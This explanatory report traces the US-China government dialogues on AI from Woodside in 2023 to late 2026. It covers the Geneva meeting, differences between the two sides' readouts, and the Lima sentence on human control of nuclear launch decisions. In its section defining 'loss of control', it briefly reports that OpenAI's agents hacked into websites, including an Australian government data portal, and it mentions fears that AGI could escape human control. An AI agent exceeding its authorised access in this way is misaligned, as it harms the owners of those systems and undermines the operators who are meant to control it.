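# Official US-China talks on artificial intelligence: aims, agenda and unclear US expectations

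## What an official AI dialogue is and who takes part

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have agreed several times to discuss its risks. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made the first such agreement in November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the official dialogue back to that agreement. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not meet again for more than two years. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, agreed with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, and the two sides met in the United States that September.

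Days later the two presidents announced a dialogue that the Chinese foreign ministry calls the China-US AI Dialogue. The US government calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which to him "means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Americans and Chinese also discuss AI outside these few meetings. Scholars and retired generals hold conferences, trade negotiators bring up chips, and presidents briefly raise AI at summits on other subjects. Press reports tend to call all of these "AI talks", although only some of them commit anyone to anything.

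### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

An official dialogue, which diplomats also call Track 1, is a meeting between people who represent their governments. A clear example is the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes as the first formal channel for the US and Chinese governments to communicate about AI.

The choice of delegates strongly affects what a meeting can cover. For the Geneva meeting, according to the US think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026), Washington picked technical experts who wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while Beijing picked foreign policy experts who wanted US chip restrictions lifted. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade negotiations, chaired the September 2026 meeting, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the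 Taiwanese outlet UDN. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Geneva was the first official AI dialogue of any kind, so the press calls both meetings "first". Moving AI into the trade talks probably helps the issue reach people close to both presidents. It also puts AI before the same negotiators as tariffs, which makes it easier for either side to offer one for the other.

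Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with non-officials. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The only US participant MLex names is the Asia Society, a private organisation, which suggests that most of the officials were Chinese. The subjects included AI, health care and food security, according to the Xinhua report in People's Daily Online, *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

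Track 2 meetings bring together only non-officials, such as academics, think-tank staff, former officials and sometimes people from companies. The longest-running one on AI is between the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds since October 2019 and three reports on AI terminology alone. More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They worked through specific scenarios to find out what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Participants cannot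 promise anything on a government's behalf, which is a large part of the attraction. Samm Sacks, a US specialist on Chinese technology, says in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by KPBS, that people can speak candidly about sensitive matters because they need not reach a public consensus.

Governments also use Track 2 meetings to prepare for official talks. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the White House's National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR that US officials floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the level at which military talks could resume and the topics they might cover. They then took the results into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. Jack Shanahan, a retired US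 Air Force general, credits years of quiet Track 2 work for a 2024 statement by the two presidents on AI and nuclear weapons. Shanahan took part in that work and may overstate its influence, but Beran, who was inside the government, describes a similar route from Track 2 meetings to official agreement.

Track 2 meetings need governments to act on what they produce. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs its own Track 2 meetings, told NPR that such meetings can buy time and prepare the ground but "they're not going to solve the giant problems on their own". Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the meetings than its predecessors.

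### Readouts, and why two of them differ

Governments seldom publish minutes of their meetings. Instead, the public gets a readout, an account of the meeting that one government publishes on its own. A readout can be a press statement, a fact sheet or, in China, a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

Readouts of the same meeting differ because each government decides which points to list and how to phrase them, and writes for readers at home as much as for the other side. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US readout and China's main readout each left out a subject on which the other government was pressing. The US readout was the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet whose full title ends with "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". It does not mention Taiwan, although the island reportedly featured prominently in the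 private talks, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* pointed out. China's main readout did not name rare earths, the metals whose export Beijing restricts and US industry needs. The White House did name them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

Chinese readouts also rely on stock phrases. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua called the September 2026 talks "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same words it had used a month earlier for the Track 1.5 conference with the Asia Society. Because Xinhua applied the phrase to both a cabinet-level negotiation and a conference with think tanks, readers can learn very little from it about either.

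A claim that appears in both governments' readouts is fairly safe to rely on, while a claim in only one is that government's version. For example, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that both governments wrote in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Their descriptions were similar, except that the White House wrote "SI" instead of "AI".

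A remark that an official makes afterwards and that neither government puts in writing is weaker still. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The quoted line is one leader's proposal and does not mention armed forces.

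Bessent may still be right. In May 2026 he was also the first to speak of an agreement to open an AI dialogue, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

### Five terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The two governments have published no shared definition, and in July 2026 the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to start by defining the term, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Any promise to test or report on "frontier" models means little while each side can decide which of its own models count.

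*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. The cases most often in the news involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online with little supervision. The US company OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Loss of control matters to the talks because a government that finds a foreign AI agent inside its own networks may mistake a malfunction for an attack. The term's scope is still unsettled. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary by 玉渊谭天 on the next round of talks, the two sides have to settle which model behaviours count as severe loss of control before they can discuss anything more complicated.

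An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their models this way, while the leading US companies mostly keep their strongest ones closed. Open release matters because neither government can recall a published model once a non-state actor (a criminal group, terrorist group or individual not acting for a government) has a copy.

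*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Trump administration accuses Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distilling leading US models, and in September 2026 it was threatening sanctions in response.

*Export controls* are government limits on selling or providing technology abroad, here mainly US limits on advanced chips. Washington introduced them for chips bound for China in 2022 and has widened them since. The latest round, in November 2026, also blocks Chinese companies from renting high-end computing power in third countries, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The best AI chip that China can buy under licence is the H200 from the US company Nvidia, but Chinese buyers have ordered few of them, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions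 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next flagship model on in-house chips. Export controls matter to the dialogue because Washington counts on them to protect its lead and Beijing wants them removed. China has also proposed its own limits on exporting Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking.

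NPR reported that, at the official level, the US side has tended to focus on cyber vulnerabilities and possible loss of control of AI, while the Chinese side has tended to focus on regime stability and making its own hardware.

### Exchanges of views, understandings and agreements

Most official dialogue is an exchange of views, in which each side sets out its position and listens to the other's, and neither promises anything. In September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the purpose of the new AI dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI".

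An understanding is a political commitment between governments that is not legally binding. One example is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that breaks an understanding does not break the law, but it loses trust and frees the other side to abandon its own commitment. Chinese officials often speak of "consensus" where Americans would say that the leaders agreed. The word can refer to a firm commitment or a loose statement of intent, so its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence.

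The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI, meaning a text that both governments accept as law. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Governments usually sign a memorandum of understanding but usually do not treat it as law. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their militaries would sign one on crisis communications.

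The US-China understandings on AI have no signed agreement behind them like the one that covers military contacts at sea. The two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents between their ships and aircraft. It provides for an annual plenary meeting and for working groups. At the talks in Shanghai in autumn 2026, officers reviewed how each side had applied a code of conduct for unplanned encounters at sea and set the agenda for 2027, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The agreement did not prevent the meetings from stopping in August 2022, in the same rupture that Beran worked to repair, but it left a format that the two sides returned to in April 2024. They have met twice a year since.

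### Official contacts, November 2023 to December 2026

The table lists the meetings between the two governments where AI was a subject or could come up again. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) gives the dates of the Beijing summit. UDN reported that the two governments had agreed to hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November, but by early December there was still no public confirmation that it had taken place. The Miami meeting, on the margins of the G20 summit of large economies, had not yet happened.

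| Date | Place | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Presidents |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials below ministerial rank |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Presidents |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Presidents |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents |
| September 2026, before the Washington summit | United States | Vice-premier and treasury secretary |
| 24–26 September 2026 | Washington | Presidents |
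| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Presidents |
| 27 November 2026 (planned; not confirmed) | Not confirmed | Government delegations |
| Mid-December 2026 (planned) | Miami | Presidents |

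## November 2023 to May 2024: the first official meeting, in Geneva

### What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met for several hours at the Filoli estate in Woodside on 15 November 2023 and spent a small part of that time on AI. Afterwards Biden told reporters about three main results. The two governments would restart cooperation against the fentanyl trade, and their militaries would talk to each other directly again. On AI, he promised to "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" (Biden, 2023, *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California*).

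The two governments described this promise differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among areas for dialogue and cooperation, beside a working group on narcotics, and does not connect the talks with risk or safety.

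Xi also complained to Biden at the meeting that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests, and that stifling China's technological progress was a way to contain the country. Biden answered that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used to undermine its own security. US and Chinese officials had much the same argument in Geneva six months later.

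The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about setting up an emergency hotline for AI. Neither government wrote about a hotline in 2023, so it was at most an idea raised at the meeting.

### What analysts expected

In *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings in January 2024, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, two US specialists on China, pointed out that "AI" in such talks could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse, and that officials would have to choose which to discuss. They suggested starting with military AI, where both countries could set common expectations for testing a system before fielding it and agree that only humans may launch nuclear weapons. They also proposed standards for sharing climate and health data safely, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content.

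Webster and Hass advised keeping the dialogue away from US export controls on advanced chips, which the Biden administration was not going to change, and China's use of machine learning for surveillance at home, which Beijing was not going to discuss. They warned that raising such subjects would turn the dialogue into a place for the "ritual airing of grievances".

Other expectations were modest. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* that such dialogues at least teach officials whom to call in an emergency. He thought neither side really understood the standards and testing systems the other was building. He saw common ground in testing powerful models before release and in keeping AI-written malware away from private individuals, whatever the two governments did to each other. Arati Prabhakar, head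 of the White House science office, also wanted the two countries to work out how to assess whether a model is safe and trustworthy.

The United States also had the practical problem of whom to send, because it had no clear counterpart to the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's lead AI regulator.

Setting a date took months. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold a first meeting, according to Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024). In Beijing in April, Wang and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed to hold formal talks, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024).

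### Two agendas for one meeting

US officials briefed reporters anonymously on Friday 10 May, four days before the meeting. According to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, the delegations would discuss how each country defines "risk" and "safety". Each would explain how it deals with AI risk at home and sets norms for AI safety, and they would exchange views on international governance. The talks would focus on advanced systems.

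The same officials said the meeting would produce no joint statement or other "deliverables". According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), they also ruled out joint research and said that US technology protection policies (export controls and similar measures) were "not up for negotiation". They compared the meeting to US talks with the Soviet Union about avoiding nuclear war, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), and expected its results to shape later rounds.

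Going without a joint statement made sense for a first meeting. Delegates with no text to negotiate can explain their positions without haggling over wording, and a failure to agree on a text cannot become the headline. The drawbacks were that each government could tell the public its own version the next day, and neither had to commit to a second meeting.

US officials were vaguer about nuclear weapons. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match a US declaration that only humans would decide to use them. When asked whether the subject would be a priority in Geneva, an official declined to "prejudge any specifics". Semafor's *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) listed the subject among the topics that were probably off the agenda, along with election interference and Chinese hacking. But an official told Axios that election interference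 might come up (*U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China*, 2024).

Beijing published its own, shorter agenda. The foreign ministry listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include the subject of Xi's complaint at Woodside, which China seemed likely to raise. US officials evidently expected this, since they announced in advance that they would not negotiate on that subject.

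### Seven hours in a hotel

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US delegation. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. According to the White House, their team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs the chip export controls.

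Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Other officials came from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state economic planner) and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. US officials had told reporters that the NDRC would lead the delegation jointly with the foreign ministry, but the ministry named Yang as the only Chinese chair in its own account, which Geopolitechs translated.

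Both governments published readouts on Wednesday.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Purpose of AI | To support sustainable development in all countries, which requires systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy | To serve people, with technology that is beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Continue to build "global consensus" | The United Nations as the main channel, leading to a framework and standards with broad support |
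| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| What comes next | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirmed that they would carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

The US and Chinese accounts both report that each side explained its approach to AI risk, but they otherwise have little in common. Each government included its own complaint and left out the other's.

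The White House did not explain what misuse it meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). A Chinese policy analyst who writes for Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which US officials often complain about. If so, both subjects that Webster and Hass had wanted to keep out came up at the first meeting. US officials had told reporters beforehand that they would raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI, so "misuse" may have covered that too.

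The Chinese complaint was probably harsher than the English phrase that news agencies quoted. The ministry wrote *xianzhi daya*, and the second word roughly means "suppress". The state newspaper Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) translated the phrase as "restrictions and suppression". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government's English website carried, used "restrictions and repression".

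The governments also differed over who should write global AI rules. Both had backed a General Assembly resolution on AI in March, but Beijing wanted the United Nations to be the main rule-making body, which Keaten and Chan noted could sideline the United States. The White House wrote only of consensus, which the Geopolitechs analyst read as reluctance to commit to "rules" or "standards" at all.

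Neither government mentioned loss of control, nuclear weapons or a date for another meeting. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides had stressed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer, so nuclear weapons probably came up. The governments put nothing about the subject in writing until the presidents' statement in Lima that November.

Early reviews were lukewarm but fairly kind. The Geopolitechs analyst called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but thought a calm conversation was an achievement, given how bad relations were. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore institute RSIS, welcomed the precedent, noted that the officials were mid-level, and expected export controls to overshadow any later round.

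### What participants said later

Two years later, four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a harsher account. They said the US delegation had arrived with high hopes, which the meeting abruptly dashed. When the Americans raised runaway AI, the Chinese delegates treated it as an academic, almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another US attempt to hold China back.

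The "high hopes" are consistent with a briefing at which US officials had promised nothing, if the hope was for a serious technical conversation and the officials had played down only the chance of a signed result. The US side got neither a signed result nor that conversation.

Center has since said much the same under his own name, in an interview before the Washington summit of September 2026. He said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the US side took the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He added that the Chinese delegates were professional and courteous, which matches the polite wording of both readouts.

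Sullivan, whose staff led the US preparations, gives a milder account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He writes that the meeting produced no significant results, but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Sullivan was arguing for new talks at the time, which gave him a reason to describe the old ones as a foundation. Center was warning US negotiators in 2026 not to expect too much, so he had an equal reason to stress the disappointment. Neither government's readout named any shared areas of risk.

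The main facts are still fairly solid. The Chinese government wrote in 2024 that it had protested against US restrictions, and the US government wrote nothing that conflicts with this. China-US Focus reported a month later that the Chinese delegates had sought to reverse the tightening technology limits. The claim that they dismissed concerns about loss of control comes only from the later interviews. The Los Angeles Times did not give the nationality of its four sources, and Center and Daniel Remler, the two participants who have spoken by name, were both on the US side.

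Chinese commentators described the same behaviour as reasonable. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times that the delegates had criticised US actions because Washington tends to use AI as a weapon to hold China down. On this view, talks on AI governance should cover chips, because a country cut off from the technology has little reason to help set limits on it.

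### Why the Chinese side turned to export controls

Several writers blame the pairing of US technical experts with Chinese foreign policy experts. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the two sides expected different conversations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the pairing a "mismatch" that pulled the talks into politics and trade. They recommend that both countries send senior officials together with real technical experts. The question of whom to send came up again when the two governments prepared for the 2026 talks.

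Within days of the meeting, the Geopolitechs analyst noted that Beijing had given the lead to the foreign ministry's America department rather than its arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI governance. The analyst concluded that China saw the dialogue chiefly as part of US-China relations, much like the climate talks, with AI safety secondary.

The contrast between experts and diplomats is easy to exaggerate. China's internet regulator and two technology ministries, which write and enforce Chinese rules on AI, also attended, while Chhabra and Center held posts in national security and diplomacy. Governments also pick delegates to suit their aims. The choice of Yang's department helps explain how the conversation turned to trade, but Beijing had already decided that it wanted to talk about chips, and Chinese engineers would probably have arrived with the same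 instructions.

Sullivan offers a different reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American diplomatic initiative that would limit a capability as "a trap". In May 2024, a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether talk of extreme risks was another way to slow China down. The United States had revised its chip rules several times in 18 months, and Biden had ordered limits on US investment in Chinese AI the previous August. Days before the meeting, Reuters reported that his administration was planning to restrict foreign access to the most advanced US models. One of the officials at the pre-meeting briefing said that the two countries were "in a competition to shape the rules of the road".

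Sullivan was not in Geneva and was describing other people's motives. But he had negotiated with Wang Yi throughout the period, and the nuclear statement supports his view. By his account, it took more than a year of negotiation to get Beijing to accept one simple sentence about human control. Beijing eventually accepted it, so the suspicion was not absolute, but the promise was narrow and did not require China to give up any computing power or models.

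One weakness of the trap explanation is that Washington proposed no limits in Geneva. US officials had said they wanted only an exchange of views. If Chinese delegates suspected a trap, it was in where the talks might lead, for instance to safety standards that US companies already met and Chinese companies did not. Americans had a similar fear. The Los Angeles Times noted that Washington had come to regret earlier deals with Beijing, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on hacking, as bad for US companies. Singer writes that the idea of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. Without that trade, Chinese negotiators could protest about chips but had nothing to gain by cooperating on risk.

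The two sides also disagreed about where AI was going. The leading US companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. Some people expect such a system to improve itself and escape human control. Chinese companies were concentrating on using AI in factories, robots and online services. Scott Kennedy told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, while Americans see only one. Sullivan said that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" and found the American worry about extreme risks abstract and hardly relevant to AI as they knew it.

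According to the Geopolitechs analyst, who had sat in on several expert discussions in the months before Geneva, some Chinese experts were also unimpressed because they believed China was already ahead in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to label AI-generated content, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations, while the United States had voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that might not survive the next election. The American experts at these meetings kept asking whether China took the worst dangers seriously, but the Chinese experts were more interested in how far US export controls and sanctions would go.

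Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow the US industry closely. Leaders of top Chinese labs have complained in public that they lack the computing power to compete at the frontier, and some have said they may never catch up. On this reading, China focused on applications because it could not get enough chips, and its diplomats presented that focus as a choice.

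Remler is probably right about the laboratories, but the remarks he cites date from around 2026 and come from people who build models, so they show little about what foreign ministry officials believed in May 2024. The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence that Beijing knew the argument. China supported the declaration, which came out of an international AI safety summit in Britain two weeks before Woodside and recognised risks at the "frontier" of AI. China's delegates in Geneva had almost certainly heard about extreme risks before.

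People can know an argument without caring about it. Center said in 2026 that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, and that China's leaders speak about them somewhat more openly since the country acquired several capable models of its own. That change is easier to explain if the indifference of 2024 was at least partly real. The strongest models were American at the time, so controlling them was an American problem.

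Of the three explanations, suspicion of US motives has the most evidence. At Woodside, Xi complained about export controls. The foreign ministry then left room for them on its agenda, its America department ran the delegation, and the readout included the protest. The Chinese delegates had come to Geneva to object to the controls, whoever the US sent. Their doubts about AGI made it easy to set aside the subject the Americans wanted to discuss.

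### No second round under Biden

Both governments spoke well of dialogue after Geneva, and the Geopolitechs analyst expected another round. A second round came closest to happening in late August 2024, when Sullivan met Wang for two days near Beijing. According to the Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two men agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) says they discussed "next steps" on AI safety and risk but does not mention another round.

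The round never took place. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that the last official AI dialogue between the two countries was the one in May 2024. China was the side that publicly promised another meeting, which suggests that Beijing saw some use in them. It may have valued them mainly as a place to argue its case on chips. The Biden administration did not intend to change its position on chips and had less than five months left in office.

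## November 2024 to April 2026: the nuclear weapons statement and a pause in talks

### The wording agreed in Lima

Biden met Xi for the last time as president on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They signed nothing on AI. Their agreement on nuclear weapons was one sentence, which each government published in its own account of the meeting.

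According to the White House, both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" but otherwise matches it word for word. Han and Yang of Xinhua reported the same substance in Chinese, writing 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control".

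The governments differed more over the text surrounding the sentence on nuclear weapons. The White House also wrote that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout left out both points. A few hours later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson published a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points in nearly the same words as the White House. Beijing evidently accepted the sentence on military AI but kept it out of the version that Xinhua circulated in China.

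The nuclear sentence does not mention AI. Only its place in the paragraph on AI connects the two subjects.

### What the sentence covers

The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which a person must make. It does not restrict the use of AI in the steps before that decision, such as detecting an attack, picking targets or advising commanders.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the launch itself. The Lima sentence is narrower and has neither word. A 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeated the wider phrase in its closing document, which China declined to endorse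 about two months before it accepted the Lima wording. The document covered much else, so the phrase may not have been the reason.

Descriptions of the agreement often overstate its scope. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, meaning the whole system of people, procedures and communications through which a leader directs nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions of that system in US doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The Lima sentence covers only the last step of decision-making.

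The US military plans to use AI in the other functions. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its sensors and commanders relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its five priorities is to include nuclear command and control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to humans. This is consistent with what Biden had agreed four months earlier. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought indirect use, through intelligence and conventional weapons, was "all but certain".

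The sentence also leaves out AI used to find the other side's weapons. Submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI could track them reliably, the country that owns them might doubt that they would survive a first strike, and would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. The danger would be the same even if humans controlled every decision.

### A warning system and ten minutes to decide

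Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, reports incoming missiles and recommends launching before they land. The country's leader has ten minutes to decide. The leader consults the duty officers, who agree with the system, and then orders a launch. The leader has kept the Lima commitment because a human made the decision, but if the system was wrong, the leader has started a nuclear war by mistake.

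Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose measuring this danger with an event tree, a method regulators use for nuclear power plants. An analyst starts with a false alarm, estimates how likely each safeguard is to miss it, and multiplies the probabilities. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and assume one false alarm a year.

| Case | Backup systems miss the error | Officers miss the error | Leader orders a launch | Yearly risk of accidental launch |
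|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard works as planned | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The system launches by itself | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Always | 1 in 10,000 |
| Officers trust the AI too much | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 |

On these numbers, an accident is ten times as likely if the leader is removed from the decision, which is the danger the Lima sentence covers. It is twenty times as likely if officers over-trust the system after watching it be right for years and have only minutes to check it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the Lima sentence does not cover it. Even the safest case is a hundred times riskier than 1 in 10 million a year, the ceiling Saltini and Pan suggest as an example.

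Real figures would be hard to get. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that there are no actual data on what reliably signals an imminent nuclear first strike. Engineers would therefore have to train and test a warning system largely on simulations. Backup systems trained on the same simulations might make the same mistake at the same time, in which case multiplying the systems' individual error rates would understate the risk.

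AI could also reduce the danger. A better system might raise fewer false alarms, and Shanahan counts improved early warning among the possible stabilising effects. That is one reason neither military is likely to give up AI in this role. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at CISS, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

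### How unofficial talks prepared the sentence

American and Chinese experts agreed on almost the same wording before their governments did. Weeks before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that participants in its Track 2 dialogue with CISS shared an understanding that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, led the dialogue's early rounds, according to the South China Morning Post. Participants made nothing public for the first few years, but later described their methods in a webinar that Brookings published as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on set topics, including how AI systems fail. Chris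 Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos on failures had the most effect. A military that believes its rival does not understand the dangers has a reason to rush its own systems into service, and the memos made that belief harder to hold.

The teams also worked through fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell whether China or the United States was having the accident. She included nuclear use in the first one without knowing whether participants were ready to discuss it, and they were. In later games, Americans and Chinese sat on the same team and dealt with a conventional war that threatened to escalate because of an AI mistake. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

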